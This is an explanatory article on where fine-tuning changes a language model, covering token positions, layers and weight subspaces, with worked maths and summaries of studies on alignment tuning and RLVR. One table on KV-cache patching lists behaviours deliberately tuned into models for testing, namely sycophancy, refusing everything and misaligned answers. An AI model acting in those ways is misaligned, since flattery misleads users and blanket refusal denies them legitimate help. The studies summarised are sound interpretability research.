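# Where fine-tuning changes a language model: token positions, layers and weight subspaces

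## What does it mean to say where a fine-tuning change is located?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large general corpus. Developers fine-tune a model to make it answer questions instead of continuing them, decline harmful requests, or solve harder mathematics problems. A fine-tuned model often differs from the original less than its behaviour suggests. Researchers have traced the difference to a small share of the words in a response, the response's opening, certain layers of the network, and a small part of its weights. These findings involve different senses of "where" and rest on different kinds of evidence. Comparing them requires knowing how a language model computes, what each stage of training does, and what an experimenter can infer from finding a change in one place.

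### How a language model computes, and how developers tune it

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prefix (all the tokens so far), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The new token becomes part of the prefix, and the model predicts the next one. A 300-token response takes 300 predictions, each with an output position counted from the first token of the response.

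Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32. At each token position the network carries a vector of several thousand numbers up through the stack, and the vector at a given layer and position is an activation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer $l$ as two additions:

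$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1})), \qquad Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

$Z_l$ holds the activations at all positions after layer $l$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, the MLP step transforms each position separately, and Norm rescales the vectors. The attention and MLP steps each add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, so layer 3's output can still reach layer 30 directly. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

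Training adjusts a model's weights, most of which are in matrices. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic operation as $h_{i+1} = W h_i + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, $b$ is a bias vector and $h_i$ is a vector of activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the activations vary with the prompt and the position, so any statement about activations depends on the text used to measure them.

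A base model is a language model that has only had its initial training, called pretraining. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes alignment tuning, the usual way to turn a base model into an assistant, as two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions. The second, preference tuning, trains it using judgements of which response is better. In the best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the judged pairs without the second model.

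Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgement with an automatic check. The model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) contrasts SFT and RLVR by whose text the model learns from. SFT raises the probability of every token in a response somebody else wrote, including phrases the base model would seldom choose, while RLVR trains the model on text it already writes some of the time.

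### Comparing predictions at an output position

To compare two models at one output position, an experimenter has to give both the same prefix. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model write a full response by greedy decoding, then checked what the base model predicted at each position after the same words. This measures how much the base model's predictions would have to change to produce the tuned model's response. It doesn't show what the base model would have written on its own, which may have diverged after the second word.

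The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose a user has asked for something dangerous and only three tokens can open the reply. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50, "Sorry" 0.30 and "The" 0.20. The tuned model gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Then

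$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base}) = 0.98\ln\tfrac{0.98}{0.30} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.50} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.20} \approx 1.16 - 0.04 - 0.03 = 1.09$$

Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 2.20. This figure is larger because the base model gives "Sure" a probability of one half while the tuned model gives it almost none, and KL divergence in this direction increases sharply with such a mismatch. If the tuned model gave "Sure" a probability of zero, the result would be infinite. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its direction is stated.

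Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties. It compares each distribution with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ and takes the mean of the two results:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example, the JS divergence is 0.30 in either direction, and its maximum possible value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. *Sparse but Critical* uses JS divergence because it is symmetric and bounded, and also because sampling often discards the least probable tokens. If two models discard different tokens, the KL divergence between them may not be finite.

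Lin and colleagues also used a coarser measure, the rank of the tuned model's chosen token in the base model's list. They count a token as shifted only if it falls below third place. "Sorry" was the base model's second choice, so they class the position as "marginal", although the token's probability more than tripled. *Sparse but Critical* puts the same position in its high-divergence group because its JS divergence is above 0.1. The reported percentage of tokens that change therefore depends partly on the threshold.

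### Comparing layers and weights

An experimenter can subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's at the same layer and token, and see at which layers the difference grows. But each layer's activations depend on the layers before it. If training altered only layer 5, the activations from layer 5 onward will generally all differ, even though the weights of layers 6 to 32 are unchanged. Sun and colleagues' main objection to localization from activations is that a component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies a signal from earlier layers, even though its own weights hold little of what training added.

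The weights permit a direct comparison. For each matrix the weight difference is $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Its overall size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two differences with the same norm can have very different structure, however, and the simplest structure is a single column times a single row:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -2 \\ 4 & 2 & -4 \\ -2 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

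All three rows are multiples of one row, so the matrix has rank one, meaning it has only one independent direction. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{54} \approx 7.35$. A weight change alters the layer's output by $\Delta W h$. For the input $h = (3, 1, 1)$, the dot product with the row is $6 + 1 - 2 = 5$, so the output moves by five times the column, $(5, 10, -5)$. For $h = (1, 2, 2)$, the dot product is $2 + 2 - 4 = 0$, so the output does not change. The output can move only along the column, and the row determines which inputs move it.

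Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of such pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

The columns $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the rows $v_i^{\top}$. The singular values $\sigma_i$, in descending order, give the strength of each piece. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the Frobenius norm equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$. Keeping the first $k$ pieces gives the closest approximation of rank $k$. Rounding alone can make singular values that would be zero slightly positive, so a researcher who calls a measured $\Delta W$ "low-rank" usually means that the first few pieces account for most of its squared norm.

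Low rank differs from sparsity, which concerns how many individual weights stayed the same. The rank-one example above changes all nine entries. A change matrix with 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere leaves six of the nine entries unchanged but has rank three, the maximum.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the weight update to low rank from the start. It freezes $W$ and trains only an update $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the update's rank cannot exceed $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning on the four models tested.

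### Four kinds of evidence

There are four ways to test whether a particular part of a model (some token positions, a layer or a set of weights) carries what the model learned in fine-tuning.

1. Measurement: compare the two models and record how much they differ in that part.
2. Transplant: copy the tuned version of the part into the base model. If the new behaviour appears, the part is sufficient for it.
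3. Removal: put the base version of the part back into the tuned model. If the behaviour disappears, the part is necessary for it.
4. Restricted training: start from the base model and let training change only that part. If the model learns the behaviour, the part has the capacity to hold it.

Measuring how far each weight moved takes the least effort of these methods, but its results are the easiest to over-interpret. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) found that the size of a weight's movement was a weak guide to its importance. They tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 13 text-classification tasks, then tested which weights mattered by "grafting", or copying a chosen subset of the tuned weights into the pretrained model. Grafting the weights that had moved furthest worked poorly. A subset of the same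 size, chosen by optimizing for task performance, did far better, and fewer than 8,500 weights, 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the tuned model's performance on every task.

The 95% is a share of the tuned model's performance, which can overstate the share of the improvement that the graft kept. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%, or 96% of the tuned score. Random guessing already gives 50%, so the graft kept 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91%. Sun and colleagues use a stricter measure in their transplants. They divide the recovered amount by the gap between the base and tuned models, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

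Activation patching is the standard way to transplant activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the identity of the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions produces a map. To study fine-tuning, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and takes the saved activations from the other model. This is less precise, because the two models differ in everything that training changed, intended or not, whereas with two prompts the experimenter chooses the difference. For example, pairing the Colosseum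 sentence with its Italian translation would locate the language instead of the landmark.

A patch can also copy only part of an activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. Copying a tuned model's coordinates in a plane that the study had singled out raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. At layer 18, sixteen such directions were enough to reach 91 to 94% of the tuned model's total performance, not of its gain over the base model.

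Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from layer $N$ already reflects the computation of every earlier layer, so a successful transplant into a late layer does not show that training made its change there. Sun and colleagues therefore transplant weights instead of activations. They swap the tuned weights of a single attention head or neuron into the base model and measure how much of the tuned model's internal state for following instructions this restores.

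Even transplanting weights can mislead if the transplanted part depends on changes elsewhere in the model. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split models at a fixed layer and ran all four combinations of lower and upper halves from the base and tuned models. The score was the logit of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token, at a point where the two models predicted different next tokens. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, swapping in the tuned upper half added 0.76 logits with the base model's lower half and 2.44 with the tuned lower half. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes in earlier layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for mathematics, the corresponding figures on mathematics prompts were 3.43 and 3.28, so the late layers worked about equally well with either lower half.

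Because of this kind of dependence, a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, transplanting either alone achieves nothing, while removing either destroys the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, transplanting either one works and removing either one has no effect. Real networks contain such redundancy. When researchers disable some attention heads, others compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they offset about 70% of the loss. A removal test would then understate the importance of the original heads.

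Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran both tests on the same tuned models. The KV cache stores keys and values computed from the tokens already processed, which attention reads when the model generates the next token. They trained LoRA versions of three models on 12 narrow tasks, gave the base model the tuned model's cache, and then gave the tuned model the base model's cache.

| | Tuned model needs its own cache | Tuned model manages without it |
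|---|---|---|
| Cache is enough for the base model | replying in German, refusing everything, sycophancy | step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| Cache is not enough | misaligned answers, when the cache lacks the last prompt token (Qwen) | extracting JSON records, semantic parsing |

Most behaviours fell into the top left or bottom right cell, where the two tests agree, but some fell into each of the other two. Where a behaviour fell also depended on how the model was trained. Models tuned with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on their cache.

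Results from restricted training are the evidence that people most often mistake for localization. BitFit trains only the bias vectors $b$, about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters. In experiments by Panigrahi and colleagues, it scored 92.4% on a sentiment task where ordinary fine-tuning scored 92.3%, so the biases can hold the skill. But grafting the biases of an ordinarily tuned model onto the pretrained one did not transfer the skill, because ordinary fine-tuning had put it elsewhere. LoRA calls for the same caution. Its success shows that a low-rank change is enough for many tasks, but not whether unrestricted training produces one.

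These results may not hold in other settings. The sparse grafts above came from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues switched to AdamW, a more widely used optimizer, good sparse grafts existed only if they penalized weight movement during training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change which components a patching study identifies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the limits of such results. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is readable there, and changing refusal by editing those activations shows that the edit works on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism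 or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak.

### Four senses of "deep"

Researchers often go on to call a localized change shallow, and the word has at least four meanings.

- Deep in the response: the tuned model's predictions still differ from the base model's hundreds of tokens in. "Shallow safety alignment" is the name for safety training that changes predictions mainly at the first few output positions.
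- Deep in the network: the change sits in late layers, far from the input. When Sun and colleagues write of "shallow" components they mean early layers.
- Hard to remove: further training, a clever prompt or an edit to the weights does not easily restore the old behaviour.
- Broad in its effects: the change shows up across many kinds of input and task.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The model uses the same weights at every output position, so a change in an early layer may affect the first word of a response, the last, or both. A rank-one $\Delta W$ has the lowest rank a weight change can have, but it acts on every input that is not orthogonal to its row space, which may be nearly all of them. Neither a change's position in the text nor its rank is enough to tell how hard it is to undo, so this has to be tested by trying to undo it.

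## Which words in a response does alignment tuning change?

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 example responses and obtained a good assistant. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment tuning teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sorts the arguments that followed into three groups: that a few examples are enough to tune a model, that updating a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. Lin and colleagues wanted more direct evidence. If alignment tuning mostly teaches a format, a base model and its tuned version should disagree mainly on the words that make up that format.

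### Ranking each word under the base model

The two models are Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, and its chat version. One of the test questions is who created Superman. The method has four steps.

1. The chat model answers by greedy decoding. It opens with "Thank you for asking!", names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and calls them "two American comic book artists and writers".
2. For each token of this response, the base model receives the question and all the response tokens before that point, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Just before "artists", it gives "writers" 58%, "cre" (the start of "creators") 16% and "artists" 13%.
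3. The position of the chat model's token in that list is its base rank. "Artists" has a base rank of 3.
4. A base rank of 1 makes the position unshifted, 2 or 3 makes it marginal, and anything above 3 makes it shifted. "Artists" is therefore marginal.

Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues also compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-2 with its chat version, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. The shifted share was slightly lower in each pair, at 5 to 7%. Llama-2's chat version had gone through RLHF and the other two tuned models only SFT, so the low share did not depend on one training method.

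The shifted tokens were similar across the pairs. Some open a response politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") and some introduce a list ("Here", "including", "1"). Others belong to warnings and refusals ("However", "cannot", "sorry", "apolog"), and "Rem", the start of "Remember", introduces closing advice. Most of the words carrying facts were unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's top-ranked tokens included "Chihuahua" and details of the animal's weight and length.

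The gap between the models also narrowed as the response went on. The average KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose close to 1 by the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions dropped below five soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

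These percentages describe small models from 2023, and there is no reason to expect the same figures from assistants with much more post-training. Even for the 2023 models, finding that the changed words are few and stylistic is not enough to conclude that alignment tuning is superficial.

### What the percentages leave out

The shared prefix helps the base model a lot. By the time the two models reach "artists", the prefix already contains a polite opening, a direct answer and two correct names. Lin and colleagues note that base models on their own tend to repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering.

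Two models can agree on most tokens when given the same prefix and still behave very differently when each writes its own response. Suppose the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's token with probability 0.777 at each position, independently. The base model would then reproduce the tuned model's first ten tokens about 8% of the time and its first twenty less than 1% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real positions are not independent and agreement is weaker near the start.

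The shared prefix can also hide a change in content. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and its base model whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. The instruct model answered no, while the base model, with a suitable prompt, correctly answered that the company had become Meta Platforms. If the two answers differ at the first word, the base model would probably continue the denial once "No" is in the prefix, and most of a factually wrong answer would count as unshifted.

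The full inputs also differ. The chat model received its official template, with system prompt instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. The base model received a plain template with the headings "Query" and "Answer". Some of the shift towards safety phrases may therefore come from the system prompt rather than the weights.

Base rank also ignores the probabilities, so a position can count as unshifted even when tuning changes it a lot. For example, a token's probability could rise from 40% to 99% while it stayed the first choice. Rank can also exaggerate a change. If a base model gives four greetings probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, a very small adjustment could put the fourth greeting first, and the position would then count as shifted.

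These differences in probability matter when a model samples its words. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is (temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding). The quality of responses from the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 depended heavily on temperature, whereas its instruction-tuned version did about equally well at all the temperatures tested. They concluded that fine-tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even fairly random sampling produces good text. A method that looks only at greedy choices and their ranks would miss much of that change.

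### How far a prompt can replace alignment tuning

If alignment tuning mainly selects a style, then showing a base model that style should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains general instructions for an assistant and three example questions with answers. They wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a closing summary. In one example, the assistant declines to help a user torture a friend who stole money and suggests other ways to handle the dispute.

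They then had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT rate safety. The average for Llama-2-7b was 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with three plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its chat version scored 4.47. Looking up similar examples for each question in a collection of 800,000 gave only 3.72, which suggests that a few well-styled examples helped more than relevant ones. On two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions:

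| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Human judges compared responses to 100 of the questions. They called most comparisons ties (71% for Mistral-7b and 75% for Llama-2-70b), and in the rest they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model. Lin and colleagues said alignment tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, and did not recommend replacing it everywhere.

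The result held up less well on other models and a different test. Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the questions in the original evaluation. In this established benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10. They compared nine base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions, and the tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. Five of the nine are below.

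| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned model on the first answer for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in the original study. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, URIAL's first-answer score hardly changed, while the tuned model's rose by 1.6 points. The 2023 result may therefore not hold for later models.

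A large part of URIAL's success also came from the decoding settings. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. The content of the examples mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's three answers but paired each with the wrong question, the same model's score fell to 5.04, below its score without examples. Removing the questions entirely lowered the score only slightly, from 7.00 to 6.94.

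URIAL's follow-up scores are weak partly because its examples show only single exchanges. Adding a second exchange to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the single exchanges and adding three two-turn examples under a separate heading instead raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned version. For first answers, adding more examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30.

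Zhao and colleagues also gave prompting and fine-tuning the same examples to learn from, which is fairer than comparing prompting with the official tuned models, which had far more training. On first answers with Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods were almost equal up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better beyond that. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better from 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. On follow-up answers, fine-tuning was clearly better with both models. It kept improving with more data even though every training example was a single exchange, while adding examples to the prompt eventually pushed the score below that of the unprompted base model. It is therefore difficult to describe what fine-tuning taught as copying a format, since it carried over to follow-up exchanges that were missing from the training data.

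If a prompt gets a good answer from the base model, the model must already have had the ability, because prompting doesn't change its weights. A failure is less conclusive, since the ability may be missing or the prompt may be poor. The gain from two-turn examples shows that a better prompt can recover some of the lost performance.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Its experiments varied the number of fine-tuning examples given to models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Performance followed a power law in that number, so each doubling of the data brought a similar proportional improvement. On mathematics and questions that require combining several facts, a handful of examples was enough to set the style of the answers, but accuracy improved a lot with further training. Fine-tuned models also became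 better at using newly added knowledge to answer such questions.

A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reply that the extra examples only made existing abilities more reliable. The hypothesis's original wording doesn't settle this, because it sets no limit on how much training counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes much of the disagreement to such undefined terms and offers a formal definition, which is relevant to the later question of whether a localized change is shallow.

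### Inserting a tuned model's words

If the two models differ at only a few positions, another way to imitate alignment tuning is to supply the tuned model's words at those positions and leave the rest to the base model. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that the base model's uncertainty was a good guide to these positions, so they could be found without a tuned version of the large model. On school mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70b gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. Alignment tuning therefore mostly changed tokens where the base model gave no single token a majority of the probability.

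A much smaller tuned model can supply the changed words. On open-ended instructions, the first choice of Llama-2-70b-chat at a shifted position was among the top three choices of Llama-2-7b-chat about 70% of the time. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, the figure was only 47%.

In this procedure, which Fei and colleagues call nudging, the large base model generates text normally. When the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, the small tuned model supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. The small model also determines when the response ends. Neither model is trained further, and nudging affects about 10% of the output tokens. The average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows.

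| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Nudging | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b and 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27b and 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7b and 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Fei and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results for each model family, which may slightly inflate the nudging scores. The small model may also contribute content as well as style. The small Gemma model alone scored 63.8% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so some of the 74.6% achieved with nudging could come from that content.

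Last-letter concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, provides cleaner evidence. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small tuned model solved 4.7%, but the two combined solved 86%, more than the large tuned model's 82%. This suggests that the base model had the ability but not the way of responding needed to use it.

This is good evidence for the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis about where abilities come from, but it fits poorly with the idea that stylistic words are unimportant. In one of the paper's examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model must say how many were not. Llama-2-70b on its own immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. With nudging, the small model supplies "Sure, I'd" at the start and then "So, let's", and the base model works through the steps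 and reaches 17. "So" and "let's" would count as discourse markers in a list of shifted tokens.

"However" can have the same effect. After a sentence supporting a claim, it commits the model to an objection, and every later word may be unshifted given that one word. Refusals are the most consequential case, because "sorry" or "cannot" near the start can decide whether the user gets any help. Lin and colleagues classify the shifted words, but finding their effect on the rest of the response requires an intervention such as nudging.

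### Supervised imitation and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) later used the three classes of position outside alignment tuning. In *The Imitation Game*, they turned competitive programming problems into word problems with worked solutions, and trained models on them either by SFT or by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model gave eight answers to each problem, and GRPO reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers then checked how each trained model's greedy choices ranked under the same model before this training.

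| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT row is close to what Lin and colleagues found in 2023, but the comparison is with models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, not with models that had only been pretrained. The starting models were two Qwen3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues do not say which of them the percentages describe.

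The difference between the rows is consistent with SFT training the model to imitate somebody else's text and GRPO reinforcing the model's own. However, SFT also ran for about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while GRPO ran for 190 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁶, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A longer or more aggressive GRPO run might have shifted more tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the words that shifted under each method. These included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm", "grid" and "output" after SFT, and "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined" after GRPO. They infer that SFT partly taught the phrasing of the training data, while GRPO made targeted changes to the reasoning. The word lists are weak evidence for this, because "count" and "sum" are also common in solutions to such problems and can reflect habits of phrasing as much as "requested"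 does.

Their accuracy figures suggest that the share of shifted tokens is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed. On held-out problems of the same kind, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.5% after SFT and to 52.2% after GRPO. If the shares in the table apply to this model, GRPO shifted only about 2 tokens per 1,000, compared with 55 for SFT, but improved accuracy by more than three times as much. Testing whether those few tokens account for GRPO's gain would require putting them into the starting model's own solutions and checking the results.

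## Do a few changed tokens account for gains in reasoning?

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team tested whether the few tokens that RLVR changes cause its gains. The team first identified where the trained model's predictions differ from the base model's, then swapped tokens between the two models at those positions and checked the answers.

### Where RLVR changes the predictions

The team's main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which it compared with two versions trained by RLVR, one using a recipe called SimpleRL and the other using DAPO. Both recipes build on GRPO, but DAPO drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. The trained model wrote 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The team then computed the JS divergence between the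 trained and base models at every token position.

On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO's looser limits on each update probably explain some of the gap. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with DAPO under a tighter limit changed fewer positions, although the most affected ones changed more. The divergence also stayed near zero at most positions in Mistral-Small-24B and in a version of Qwen3-8B trained for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model.

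These shares depend partly on how the team handled unlikely tokens. Its sampling procedure keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.7, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. The team computed divergence on these shortened lists, which can hide real changes. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.72 to 0.99 and one other token has the rest. The procedure keeps only the top token for both models, so the divergence is zero, but it would be about 0.09 on the full distributions. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions.

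Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem and the late rise to how the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses were much less regular than the average, with large divergences scattered throughout.

SFT of Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 example responses produced many more high-divergence positions. Divergence was again highest near the start of the response, but it stayed elevated throughout. The examples were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a separate reasoning model, so the training text differed as well as the training method. SFT on the base model's own correct solutions might change fewer positions.

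### Swapping tokens between the two models

The team's experiment, called cross-sampling, uses one model as the writer and the other as the supplier of occasional tokens.

1. Both models receive the problem and the response so far, and each assigns probabilities to the next token.
2. The experimenter computes the JS divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold (0.03 to 0.1 in the main experiments), the supplier provides the next token. Otherwise the writer does.
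4. The new token joins the prefix that both models receive, and the procedure repeats.
5. After a set number of swaps, the writer finishes the response alone.

Swapping in the trained model's tokens while the base model writes tests whether those tokens are sufficient for the gain, and swapping in the base model's tokens while the trained model writes tests whether the trained model's tokens are necessary. The table gives the average number of tokens the swaps changed per response, their share of the response, and the accuracy before and after the swaps.

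| Test and recipe | Trained tokens inserted into base model's text | Accuracy | Base tokens inserted into trained model's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% to over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.52% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% to under 4% |
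| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.47%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.89%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

The counts leave out swaps in which the supplier provided the token that the writer would have used anyway. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, the supplier provided about 75 tokens per response, and 38 of them differed from the writer's. Many swaps change nothing because the two models can draw the same token even when their probabilities differ. Suppose the base model draws "so" or "but" with probability 0.5 each, while the trained model draws them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The JS divergence is 0.10, which is enough to trigger a swap under most of the thresholds used, but two independent draws give the same word half the time.

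Some of the recovery follows from the design. Cross-sampling in effect creates a mixed model, which has the supplier's probabilities at swapped positions and the writer's everywhere else. The team proves a limit on how far this mixed model can be from the supplier. If a swap happens wherever the KL divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the number of swaps is unlimited, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{mixed}\,\|\,\text{supplier}) \le \varepsilon N$$

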